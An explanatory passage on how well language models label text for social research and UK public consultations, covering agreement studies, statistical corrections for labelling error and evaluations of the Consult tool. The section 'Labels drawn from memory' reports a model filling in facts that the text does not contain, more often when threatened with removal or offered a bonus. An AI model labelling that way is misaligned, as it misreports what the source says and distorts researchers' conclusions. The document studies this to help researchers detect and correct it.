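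> The 14 is full by the time it reaches us. Most mornings we let two go past, and the children get to school late.

One coder chooses "delay" because the children are late. The other doesn't, because the buses came on time and were merely full. Both have followed the rule, and a third opinion from a model wouldn't settle the matter. The council could repair the rule like this:

> Label a comment "delay" if the writer says that a bus ran late, didn't come or took longer than the timetable allows. If the writer was late because the bus was full, use "crowding" instead.

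Now both coders will choose "crowding". But a council that wants to know how many people the bus service makes late would need a different rule, one that counts this comment. Agreement between coders shows that they read the rule in the same way, but the rule may still not measure what the council wants to know.

The revised rule still doesn't cover texts that predict a bus delay, such as "Your new route will make me late for work." Few people would think of such a case in advance, so it helps to look at texts to which the models give different labels.

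When a model and a human coder disagree, the cause may be the model, the coder or the codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, suggest reading five to ten texts from each common type of error and asking which label the written rule supports. If it supports the person's label, the model made a mistake, and a better model or prompt may help. If it supports the model's label, the person was probably wrong. If the rule is unclear, it should be revised only when the same defect appears in most of the texts. Sometimes the coders would need a new decision about what to measure, which the researcher should make openly instead of presenting it as a clarification.

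Tai and Li tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on two published codebooks, and the repairs reduced the targeted errors in held-out texts. In the first codebook, for reports of political violence in Pakistan, the model scored lowest on the category "other", with an F1 of 0.40. A leftover category needs its own rules, because otherwise coders have to guess when nothing else fits.

### Models, doctoral students and crowd workers

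In an early and influential study, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than crowd workers on tasks that included judging whether a text was relevant and what position it took. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cost about a thirtieth as much per text. But crowd workers are a low baseline, since they are often untrained and have little reason to read carefully.

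Nakamura, Tan and Yean used a more demanding one. From each of 14 published political science studies, they took 100 random texts and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the texts. The three researchers, who are doctoral students, also labelled them, using the same codebooks and without discussing difficult cases. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

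The table shows average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), with the studies split by how well the doctoral students agreed with one another.

| | Students with one another | Models with students, except Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Recent models therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. Crowd workers did consistently worse.

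People and models also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues compared the models' labels with those of one student at a time. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched this student on 89% of the texts where the other two students agreed, but on only 66% of those where the other two disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided the students. For one such text, coders had to decide whether a party manifesto was using moral rhetoric. It said that nobody needs a safety net unless someone has turned the health system into a high-wire act.

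Experts also found some texts hard to label. Five specialists with doctorates labelled 20 texts each from two of the studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least.

Clearer rules did help on a task that asked whether a Cold War adviser was writing mainly about an adversary's politics or its military. With a more detailed codebook, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the students. The students had seen the texts before and one of the researchers wrote the new codebook, so practice may explain part of the students' gain. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

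### Testing the result

Agreement among the students was often poor. In 11 of the 14 studies, alpha was below 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, and for emotive language in parliament it was slightly below zero. Some of the values were low because "yes" was rare, which makes alpha very sensitive to a few labels. Still, matching people who often disagree with each other is weak evidence that a model's labels are good.

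Two further reasons for doubt are that the researchers were their own human coders and that GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, drafted the codebooks from the published articles. The researchers checked and corrected the drafts, but the wording might still suit models better than people.

They therefore repeated the test on 100 texts from each of three datasets with codebooks that other researchers had written. The original coders' labels were also available.

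| Task | Human agreement | GPT-5.5 with the original coders |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence from a British manifesto about economic policy, social policy or neither? | 0.45 (original coders with one another) | about 0.44 |
| Is a sentence from a European manifesto nostalgic? | 0.56 (original coders with one another) | 0.54 |
| Which of 12 types of violence does a report from Pakistan describe? | 0.46 (students with the original labels) | 0.64 |

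This largely answers the objection about the codebooks and partly answers the one about the coders, because the comparison in the first two rows no longer depends on the students' labels. Weaker models didn't always do as well. The original labels come from published datasets, so some of them may have been in the models' training data, which could help explain the high figure for Pakistan.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show how models compare with a trained team, and training can make a large difference. Tai and Li describe a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while outsiders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model that matched the outsiders would be far behind the team. Much of what the team learned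 in training was probably unwritten conventions, and a model can follow a convention only if it is in the codebook.

### Texts with a clear answer

Haman's benchmark, ContentBench, gives much more favourable results. In September 2025 he had 59 cheap models sort 1,000 short posts about academic research into sincere praise, serious criticism, sarcastic criticism, questions and remarks on procedure. The best ten gave the expected label for 97% to almost 100% of the posts, for $1 to $5 per 50,000 posts. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the expected label for 80% of the 500 posts spread evenly over the five categories.

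The good models differed from the rest in how well they recognised sarcasm. One post sarcastically called a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point test "exactly the kind of robust, scalable impact we need". Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm, and most took the post for genuine praise. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, labelled 76% of the balanced set correctly but only 4% of a separate set of difficult sarcastic posts.

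These scores are so high partly because the benchmark contains no doubtful cases. Models wrote the posts, and Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. He then checked the labels himself, but no team of human coders labelled the posts independently. The results show that cheap models can match expensive ones on clear texts. A real collection also contains comments like the one about the full bus, which this selection method would discard.

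### Trained coders and a blind judge

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, used trained coders and a much harder codebook. After three rounds of joint practice, three people labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant, choosing any number of 72 codes for each. Five models did the same task.

When a message can have several codes, agreement is the number of codes that both sides chose divided by the number that either chose. If a person picks "grading" and "feedback" and a model picks "grading" and "lesson planning", they share one of three codes, so the score is 0.33. The trained coders averaged 0.52 with one another and the models averaged 0.30 with the coders, so the models would have failed by the standard of Nakamura and colleagues.

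An education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. Excluding ties, the researcher preferred the person's codes to the model's 51.5% of the time, a difference from 50% that could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people and Gemini 3.5 Flash won 58%, though neither is clearly above 50%. GPT-4o won 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%.

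The expert's preferences also depended on the code. For planning an entire lesson, the expert accepted 56% of the disputed labels that came from models and 32% of those from people. For "tiered scaffolding", which means giving pupils different levels of support, the figures were 27% and 86%. Each code had few disputed cases, typically about 18.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues conclude that the trained coders shared a habit of applying some codes too narrowly. They may be right, but the expert had not taken part in the practice rounds and, like the models, may not have known the conventions the coders had agreed on. A second expert might have agreed with the coders. The study shows that low agreement alone does not prove that the labels are bad. If a model falls short in step 5 of the procedure, it is worth having someone judge a sample of the disagreements blind before rejecting the model.

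The study also shows why step 5 needs a random sample. When all five models assigned a code, the human coders had assigned it too in 63% of cases, compared with 12% when only one model did. But 32% of the codes that people chose were not assigned by any model, and someone who reads only the texts on which models disagree will not find these omissions.

### Labels drawn from memory

A label can be true but wrong for the task. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often newspapers mention a person's occupation. If an article names a famous singer but not her job, the correct label is "not stated". A model that answers "singer" has relied on its training instead of the article.

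In October 2026, Wang and Song tested three models for *When the Text Is Silent* (2026). They put the names of 995 public figures into short invented texts and asked the models for each person's occupation, age group and country, using only the text. When a text contradicted the known facts about a celebrity, for example by calling them a plumber from Winnipeg, none of the models answered from memory.

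When the text gave no information about a celebrity's occupation, age group or country, GPT-5.6 Luna still supplied the real occupation in 17% of cases, the age group in 15% and the country in 7%. It never did this for made-up names. Told only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it classified her as an entertainer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not tell.

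The usual checks would miss this error because 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity. A human coder who recognised the name might make the same mistake and agree with the model. The error affects only well-known names, so it could distort comparisons between famous and unknown people.

Pressure to be accurate made the problem worse. When the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, Luna's rate for occupations rose from 17% to 26%. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised it to 29%.

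Two remedies brought the rate down to zero. One was a reminder that the person in the text may share a name with a celebrity but is someone else, and the other was to replace names with a placeholder. With the reminder, however, Luna became less accurate about gender even where pronouns made it clear (78% instead of 86%). Replacing names avoided that problem, but it doesn't work if the task is to identify who a text is about.

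Wang and Song's texts were only about a sentence long, so the rates may differ for ordinary documents. Still, a test sample can easily include a few texts that don't contain the answer, to check whether the model responds that it can't tell.

### When a small trained classifier is better

As with summaries, researchers used to train a separate model for each labelling task. These classifiers, built on small language models such as BERT or RoBERTa, learn from thousands of labelled examples and run quickly and cheaply on an organisation's own computers. They also learn labelling conventions from the examples, so nobody has to write them down.

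*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested how often a prompt alone can replace a purpose-built method. The researchers used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible label, on 46 test sets from recent research papers. With no training examples, Jev matched or beat the method in the original paper on 12 of them. It did so on five of the six test sets with two labels, but on none of the five with more than 300. Models from three other companies gave similar results. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult tasks, so the success rate on everyday ones may be higher.

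Jev most often fell short because the human coders followed a convention that the label's name didn't convey. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, the coders also used "incitement to violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the coders gave it to 150. Stating such conventions in the prompt helped by only 2.5 points on average, a small part of the gain from a full set of improved questions.

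Labelled examples closed much more of the gap between Jev and the papers' methods. With 500 examples for training and some more for checking, small classifiers closed a median of 59% of the gap. Jev closed 72% when a program used the same examples to improve its questions. Further training of Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger open model, closed 97%. A small classifier is therefore not the most accurate way to use a few hundred examples. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that training on few examples can also give unstable results.

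Small classifiers do better when labelled examples are plentiful. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The small classifiers were about as accurate or better, and 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster. But they were trained on between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled texts, which few offices have. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested two collections of scientific citations and also found that small classifiers trained on each collection beat the best prompted model.

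A trained classifier's lower running cost matters mainly at high volume. Some of Haman's best models cost $5 per 50,000 posts, or a hundredth of a cent per post. In a pilot by Nakamura and colleagues, crowd workers took a median of 10.7 minutes for 20 texts, so two people would need about nine hours in total to label 500 training examples each. At $35 an hour that is about $300, enough to have a cheap model label three million posts. A council with 1,000 comments therefore has no financial reason to train a classifier, but a company that sorts millions of messages a day does. An organisation may also have reason to train one if it can't send its texts to an outside provider or needs exactly the same labels from the same text years later, although an open general model on its own computers could also meet those needs.

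The two kinds of model can be combined. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small classifier labelled survey answers, and any labelled with less than 50% confidence were sent to GPT-3.5. This gave an F1 of 0.975 at 4.4% of the cost of sending everything to GPT-3.5. A current model would handle the uncertain answers better, but the method works only if the classifier's confidence is low where it tends to be wrong, which can be checked on a labelled sample.

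## Correcting conclusions drawn from machine-labelled text

Most people label texts to count or compare something. A council may want to know what share of the comments on its bus plan complain about delays, and whether that share is higher in one district than another. Labels accurate enough for sorting comments into folders can still lead to wrong answers to both questions, because the errors rarely cancel out.

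### A difference that doesn't exist

Suppose the council receives 5,000 comments from the north of the city and 5,000 from the south, and 10% of the comments from each district actually complain about delays. The model finds 90% of these complaints in both districts. It rejects 95% of the other comments in the north but only 90% in the south, because many southern residents ask for "later buses" in the evening and the model labels some of these requests as complaints.

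| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| True share of complaints | 10% | 10% |
| Complaints the model finds, as a share of all comments | 9% | 9% |
| False alarms, as a share of all comments | 4.5% | 9% |
| Measured share | 13.5% | 18% |

The model labels 94.5% of the northern comments and 90% of the southern ones correctly, but it overstates the share of complaints in both districts and produces a false gap of 4.5 points between them. The gap would be highly significant in an ordinary test, because it is more than six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). Collecting more comments would make the false gap look more certain, because the test accounts for chance but not for wrong labels.

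In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami, Hinck and colleagues simulated an analysis with labels that were 90% accurate. Their 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 40% of the time.

The same thing happens with real texts and current models. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied whether online discussions become more toxic as replies pile up, using 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already labelled. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged as toxic 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Deeper replies address other people more often, so with Haiku's labels toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, while with the crowd workers' labels it fell by 0.12 points. Adding an instruction that addressing someone is not in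 itself toxic made the distortion worse.

A good overall agreement score doesn't rule out this kind of error. Yue calculated that labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) and the right overall share of toxic comments could still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. That range is the worst case, and in most of the collections tested, labels that agreed better with people distorted the trend less. But among seven language models that flagged the same number of comments, the two that agreed best with the crowd workers distorted the trend most.

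### Correcting for known error rates

If the council knows the model's sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity, it can work backwards from the measured share to the true one. The measured share consists of the complaints the model finds and its false alarms:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with the true share gives:

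measured share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the north this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10. For the south it is 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10, so the false gap disappears.

The formula needs accurate error rates. If the council's figure for the northern specificity is one point too high or too low, the corrected share shifts by about one point. The formula also needs separate rates for each district. If the council checks the model on a mixed sample, it will find an average specificity of 0.925 and apply it to both districts. The corrected shares are then 7.3% and 12.7%, so the false gap grows from 4.5 to 5.5 points.

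Yue found this with the news comments. Correcting Haiku's labels with its overall error rates more than doubled the false rise in toxicity, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

### Correcting with a random human sample

A more reliable method uses human labels to measure the model's average error directly. Survey statisticians have long known the simplest version as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to regressions and other analyses that use machine predictions. For a share, the estimate is:

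mean of all machine labels + mean of (human label − machine label) in a random sample

Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments, using 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else, and marks 13.5% as complaints. A person then labels a random 500 of them, and the human labels average 0.035 less than the model's labels for the same comments. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected share of 0.135 − 0.035 = 0.10, or 10%.

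The standard error has two parts, one for the 500 differences and one for the 10,000 machine labels. With the northern error rates, the differences have a variance of 0.0538 and the machine labels 0.1168:

√(0.0538 / 500 + 0.1168 / 10,000) ≈ 0.011

The combined estimate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but with a standard error of √(0.09 / 500), or 1.3 points. Reaching 1.1 points without the model would take about 755 human labels, so the 10,000 machine labels improve precision about as much as 255 more human labels would.

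This gain depends on the quality of the machine labels. With the southern specificity of 0.90, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, slightly larger than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) adapts the method to the quality of the machine labels by multiplying each one by a weight, chosen from the data, before the calculation. In the southern example, a weight of about one half reduces the standard error to 1.1 points.

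Design-based supervised learning, a method from Egami and colleagues, applies the same idea to individual texts, so that a researcher can use the corrected labels in a regression. In its simplest form, every text outside the human-labelled sample keeps its machine label. For each text in the sample, the researcher subtracts the machine label from the human label, divides the difference by the text's chance of selection, and adds the result to the machine label. Here that chance is 1 in 20, so a comment that only the model marked as a complaint gets 1 − 20 = −19, and one that only the person marked gets 0 + 20 = 20.

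These numbers are meaningless as labels for individual comments, but their averages for the whole collection and for each district are correct apart from chance error. The bias in the machine labels therefore no longer distorts a comparison of the districts. In practice, researchers first train a statistical model to predict the human label from the machine label and other information, which can reduce the standard error further.

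### What the corrections assume

Neither method assumes that the model is accurate, but both depend on how the human-labelled sample is chosen. Every text in the collection must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The sample can't simply be the first 500 comments to arrive, texts on which several models disagree, or texts used to write the codebook or choose the prompt.

The sample must also be large enough to contain some of the model's errors. In the northern example, the model mislabels 5.5% of comments, so about a quarter of samples of 25 would contain no errors. In those samples, both the correction and its apparent uncertainty would be zero.

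Without good human labels, researchers have to rely on other assumptions. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement between three or more models. They assume that the models' errors are independent among texts with the same true label and similar measured features. All seven language models that Yue tested flagged "you" too often, so a researcher using this method would at least have to include that word among the features. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does not assume independent errors and calculates a range for the true share instead of a single figure, but it needs outside information about the models' accuracy.

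Many studies use labels to explain something else, for example by testing whether posts that allege corruption are more likely to disappear. Errors in the labels distort these analyses too. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages for both situations. Some packages can correct for errors only when the label is the outcome, and some only when it is an explanatory variable, so the choice of package depends on how the analysis uses the label.

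### How often the conclusions are wrong

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of machine labels, and counted the machine result as wrong if it led to a different conclusion from the human labels.

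The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%, while labels assigned at random would give 53%. The 31% is an average of two rates. With GPT-4o's labels, the test found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed or reversed the difference in 36% of the cases where they showed one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Better models would probably lead to fewer wrong conclusions, since larger models had lower error rates in the study, though the gains were small among the largest.

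Errors were more likely when the p-value was close to 0.05, the threshold below which researchers conventionally call a result significant. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the machine labels produced a false positive almost 70% of the time. Some of these errors are minor, because a p-value of 0.06 with one set of labels and 0.04 with the other counts as a wrong conclusion even if the estimated differences are nearly the same. But errors were also common far from the threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by 41% on average.

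Prompt wording may matter more than the researchers' results suggest. How detailed a prompt was and whether it contained examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation that they could explain. But they could explain only 15% of the total variation, and they had already controlled for the accuracy of the labels, which a better prompt would improve.

Prompt wording matters much more when a researcher tries several prompts and reports the one that gives a significant result. By choosing among the seven best models and a handful of prompts for each task, a researcher could have found a significant difference for 70% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With all 18 models, the figure was 94%. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, found that the choice of model and prompt also changed the size, direction and significance of results in studies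 of finance and politics. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

### Human labels and missed effects

Human labels protected well against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when researchers relied on machine labels or mixed the two without a correction. The best correction reduced the rate to the intended 5%.

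But the corrections also missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than the uncorrected mixture. Suppose the true shares in the council's two districts are 10% and 14%, the model's error rates in both are those from the northern district, and a person labels 250 comments from each. The corrected difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the council would miss a real four-point difference more often than not. Machine labels alone would give a standard error of about 0.7 points and nearly always a significant result, but they would also nearly always give a significant result for the false gap. The corrections therefore miss real differences mostly because their margin of error reflects the actual uncertainty, and more human labels would reduce the number missed.

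It is less clear whether machine labels are worth adding to a human sample. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, using 1,000 human labels alone led to a wrong conclusion in about 20% of cases, fewer on average than any method that used a model. But Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected machine labels often gave more precise estimates than the human sample alone. The results may differ because models did badly on several of the 37 tasks Baumann and colleagues used, and poor machine labels can add more noise than information, as in the southern district.

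*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) also found that results with design-based supervised learning depended on the dataset. On some datasets, the method behaved oddly when experts had labelled nearly every text, and agreement between the model and the experts did not predict which datasets these were. Calculating both estimates and comparing their standard errors is therefore sensible.

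### Are human labels the truth?

All these corrections move the result towards the one human labels would give, which helps only if those labels are right. Ludwig and colleagues define the truth as whatever the researcher or a suitable expert would record after reading each text carefully, given unlimited time and money. Careful human labels are correct by that definition, but labels made in a hurry may still be wrong.

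Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single correct label. They found that people and models have trouble with the same texts, which supports this view. A correction that treats one person's label as the truth then gives a precise result even where the codebook doesn't determine which label is right.

The news comments offer some support for this doubt about human labels. Replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when the majority of all available crowd workers decided what was toxic, but only 1.63 times as likely when a single worker decided. Correcting towards one person's labels would thus have given a much weaker result than correcting towards the group's.

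Ambiguity can't be the whole problem, though. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human coders disagreed and still found wrong conclusions in 31% of cases. Tasks with high human agreement were no safer. However, many of the texts had only one human label, so some ambiguous ones must have remained.

### Ambiguity-aware bounds

Nakamura and colleagues propose a range, rather than a single corrected figure, to cover every defensible way of labelling the ambiguous texts. For a share, the lower bound counts all of these texts as "no" and the upper bound counts them all as "yes". Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 comments are clear and 800 of these complain about delays. The other 500 are ambiguous, like the comment about the full bus, which could count as a delay complaint under the council's original rule. The share of comments that complain about delays then lies between 8% and 13%.

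Researchers can estimate how many of the 10,000 comments are ambiguous without reading them all. Several models label the collection, and their disagreement gives a first estimate. People then review a random sample, decide whether another label would be defensible for each text, and correct the estimate in the same way as a measured share. If they are unsure, they should call the text ambiguous, because overlooking ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow.

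The researchers tried this on a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. They reviewed 200 of about 4,500 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. One called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not suggest that the Security Council should deal with it. Both the uncorrected regression and design-based supervised learning gave fairly precise estimates, but the bounds were so wide that other defensible labels could have reversed the direction of an effect.

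The precise estimates may still be right, because the bounds describe the most extreme case, in which every ambiguous passage is labelled in whichever way moves the result furthest. That is unlikely to happen by chance. The bounds also rely on human judgement, since one of the researchers made the final decision about which passages were ambiguous. Wide bounds are most useful as a warning that the codebook needs improving. If they remain wide after it has been improved, a report should give them alongside the corrected estimate.

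### How many human labels to buy

The following rules are for estimating or comparing shares in a large collection. They use a 95% margin of error, which is about twice the standard error.

1. Have a person label 100 random texts. Note the share that belongs to the category and the share on which the person and the model differ.
2. Choose the margin of error that the decision requires. The number of human labels needed is roughly 4 × the share of differing labels / margin². If they differ on 5.5% of texts, a margin of three points takes about 240 labels and a margin of two points about 550. A pilot of 100 texts gives only a rough estimate of that 5.5%, so it is wise to buy more than the formula suggests.
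3. Check whether the model helps. Without it, the number is roughly 4 × share × (1 − share) / margin², or 400 labels for a category with a share of 10% and a margin of three points. If this number is the smaller one, use the weighted version of the correction or the human labels alone.
4. Plan for the comparison, not just the total. Estimating the difference between two equal groups to within three points takes about 490 labels in each group, four times as many in all as a single share.
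5. For a rare category, draw more of the sample from texts that the model marked or was unsure about. Record each text's chance of selection, keep it above zero for all of them, and use a method that takes these chances into account.
6. Set the number in advance. Someone who keeps buying labels until the result becomes significant will find too many false differences. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method for estimating a share that stays valid whenever the buying stops.

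Choosing carefully which texts to label by hand can save many labels. Yue sampled comments that would affect the trend most and whose human labels were hardest to predict. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity among 1.25 million comments. The confidence intervals were about three quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning with a plain random sample. The random sample would need nearly 80% more labels to match that width.

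A council with only 1,000 comments could have someone label all of them in about a day, at half a minute per comment, and then would not need to correct for the model's errors.

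## Analysing thousands of documents: public consultations and research reviews

The council with the bus plan knew what it wanted to count, but governments often don't know what people will write about in a public consultation. Someone has to find the themes in the responses before counting them. Researchers who review medical studies know what they're looking for, but they may have to find 200 relevant studies among 10,000 search results. Both groups have tested language models at full scale.

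### How Consult works

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. In a manual analysis, officials or consultants read a sample, draw up a list of themes, and train a team to read every response and assign themes to it. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, does much of this with a language model. The model is GPT-4o, according to the tool's transparency record, *Consult*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The process has seven steps, including checks by officials.

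1. The model adds background to the consultation question, which may mean little on its own.
2. It labels each response as for or against the proposal.
3. It reads the responses in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges duplicates and rewrites the themes in neutral words. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
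5. Officials edit the list and sign it off.
6. The model assigns any number of the approved themes to each response and gives a reason.
7. Officials look at each response they check beside its suggested themes, and correct the themes with tick boxes.

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar tool on Google's Gemini models. To find themes, the tool runs a model several times independently, with the responses in a different order each time. It later assigns a theme to a response only if a majority of runs agree. It also lists themes that only a few people raised but that could matter to policy.

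### Finding the themes

Consult's first test on a live consultation was in Scotland, where a consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures drew about 2,000 responses. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report that the Scottish officials were pleasantly surprised by the first list of themes but found signing it off exhausting. Several times, the officials read a short list, a longer list and sample responses for each theme, then asked an engineer to merge, split or rename themes. Each round was as hard as the last, partly because they feared that any mistake would be final.

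Some of their changes served a purpose the model could not have known. For example, they split a theme on "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform. But they later felt they had changed too much. When they checked the sorted responses, they marked 14% as containing a theme missing from their edited list, and on a second look they often found that theme in Consult's original long list.

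Consult did not detect the gaps itself. It used the label "other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. A theme that is missing at sign-off therefore tends to stay missing, however well the model sorts the responses.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) measured how many themes the tool misses. On 11 questions that people had already analysed without seeing its output, the tool found 124 of their 165 themes (75%), with a range of 57% to 85% by question. Only half of the tool's themes matched a human one, but the rest may include real themes that people overlooked as well as trivial or invented ones. In live consultations, where officials started from the tool's list and edited it, 90% of the final themes came from the tool.

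To catch missing themes, the department has officials read a random sample of responses, which takes one to five hours per 100. By a rough calculation, a theme found in 5% of responses has just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of not appearing in a random sample of 59. For a theme found in 1% of responses, the sample needs to be about 300 to make that chance equally low.

Results may be worse for long, complicated texts. In Itad's *The Evaluators guide to generative AI* (2026), evaluators who tried the commercial tool CoLoop on their transcripts describe its themes as oversimplified and inadequate for their questions. CoLoop had transcribed the recordings with only minor mistakes.

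### Sorting the responses

Three evaluations compared the themes Consult produced with the final list officials chose after reviewing them. In the largest, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers about disability benefits. The figures for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water sector in England and Wales, come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* and the Incubator for AI's *Insights*.

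| Consultation (2025) | F1, Consult with reviewers | F1, reviewers with one another | Answers with Consult's themes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | not measured | 60% |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 | 64% to 69% |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | 73% |

The F1 score here is an average over answers. If a reviewer assigns three themes to an answer and Consult assigns only two of those, the answer scores 0.8.

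In the last two rows, Consult agrees with reviewers more than they agree with each other, but the design of the tests favours that result because the reviewers edited Consult's suggestions. Suppose two reviewers each independently change the themes of 30% of the answers. Each agrees with Consult on 70%, but they agree with each other only on the 49% that both left unchanged, plus any answers where they made the same change. Even a tool no better than a third reviewer would therefore get the higher agreement score. Reviewers in a hurry may also accept a suggestion they would not have chosen themselves.

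The transport department's tool had an F1 of 0.75 when compared with answers people had sorted without seeing its output, and 0.93 when compared with its own suggestions after people had corrected them. Seeing the suggestions may explain part of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the two tests used different questions. On a subset of questions where more than one person had sorted the answers, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another.

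An early test of Consult also had people sort answers themselves. Two policy advisers and the tool each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided which themes were correct. Consult chose the correct themes 62% of the time, while the two advisers did so 70% to 73% of the time. The advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer, in about 2.5% of cases, and Consult made none. The test was small and used an early version, but it suggests that Consult was then somewhat worse than an experienced official, which the later tests could not have shown.

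Another problem with the disability benefits evaluation is that the 0.71 and the 0.82 come from different phases. Two people reviewed each answer in the first phase, which produced the 0.71, and one person reviewed each answer in the second, which produced the 0.82. Experts revised the themes between the phases. For a separate set of answers submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers, and 0.86 in the second. Since the score can almost double between phases, comparing scores across them is weak evidence of whether Consult or a person sorts better.

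### What 83% and 55% count

On the water responses, Consult chose exactly the same themes as at least one human reviewer for 83% of answers, according to the Incubator's summary. The government's announcement similarly says that Consult agreed with "one or both of the groups" almost 83% of the time. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reported the figure without this qualification, as 83% agreement with human analysts, compared with 55% between two human teams.

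So Consult had two chances to match and the human teams had one. The like-for-like figures are 64% to 69% for Consult with a single reviewer, and 55% for the reviewers with each other. If 64% and 69% are the rates for the two groups, all the figures fit together:

both groups match Consult = 64% + 69% − 83% = 50%

The two groups agreed with each other on 55% of answers. On 50% they both also matched Consult, and on the other 5% they agreed with each other but not with Consult, so those answers are the most likely to be real errors. Consult's remaining lead of 9 to 14 points also does not prove that it sorts better than people, because the reviewers were again editing its suggestions.

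### Do the errors change the findings?

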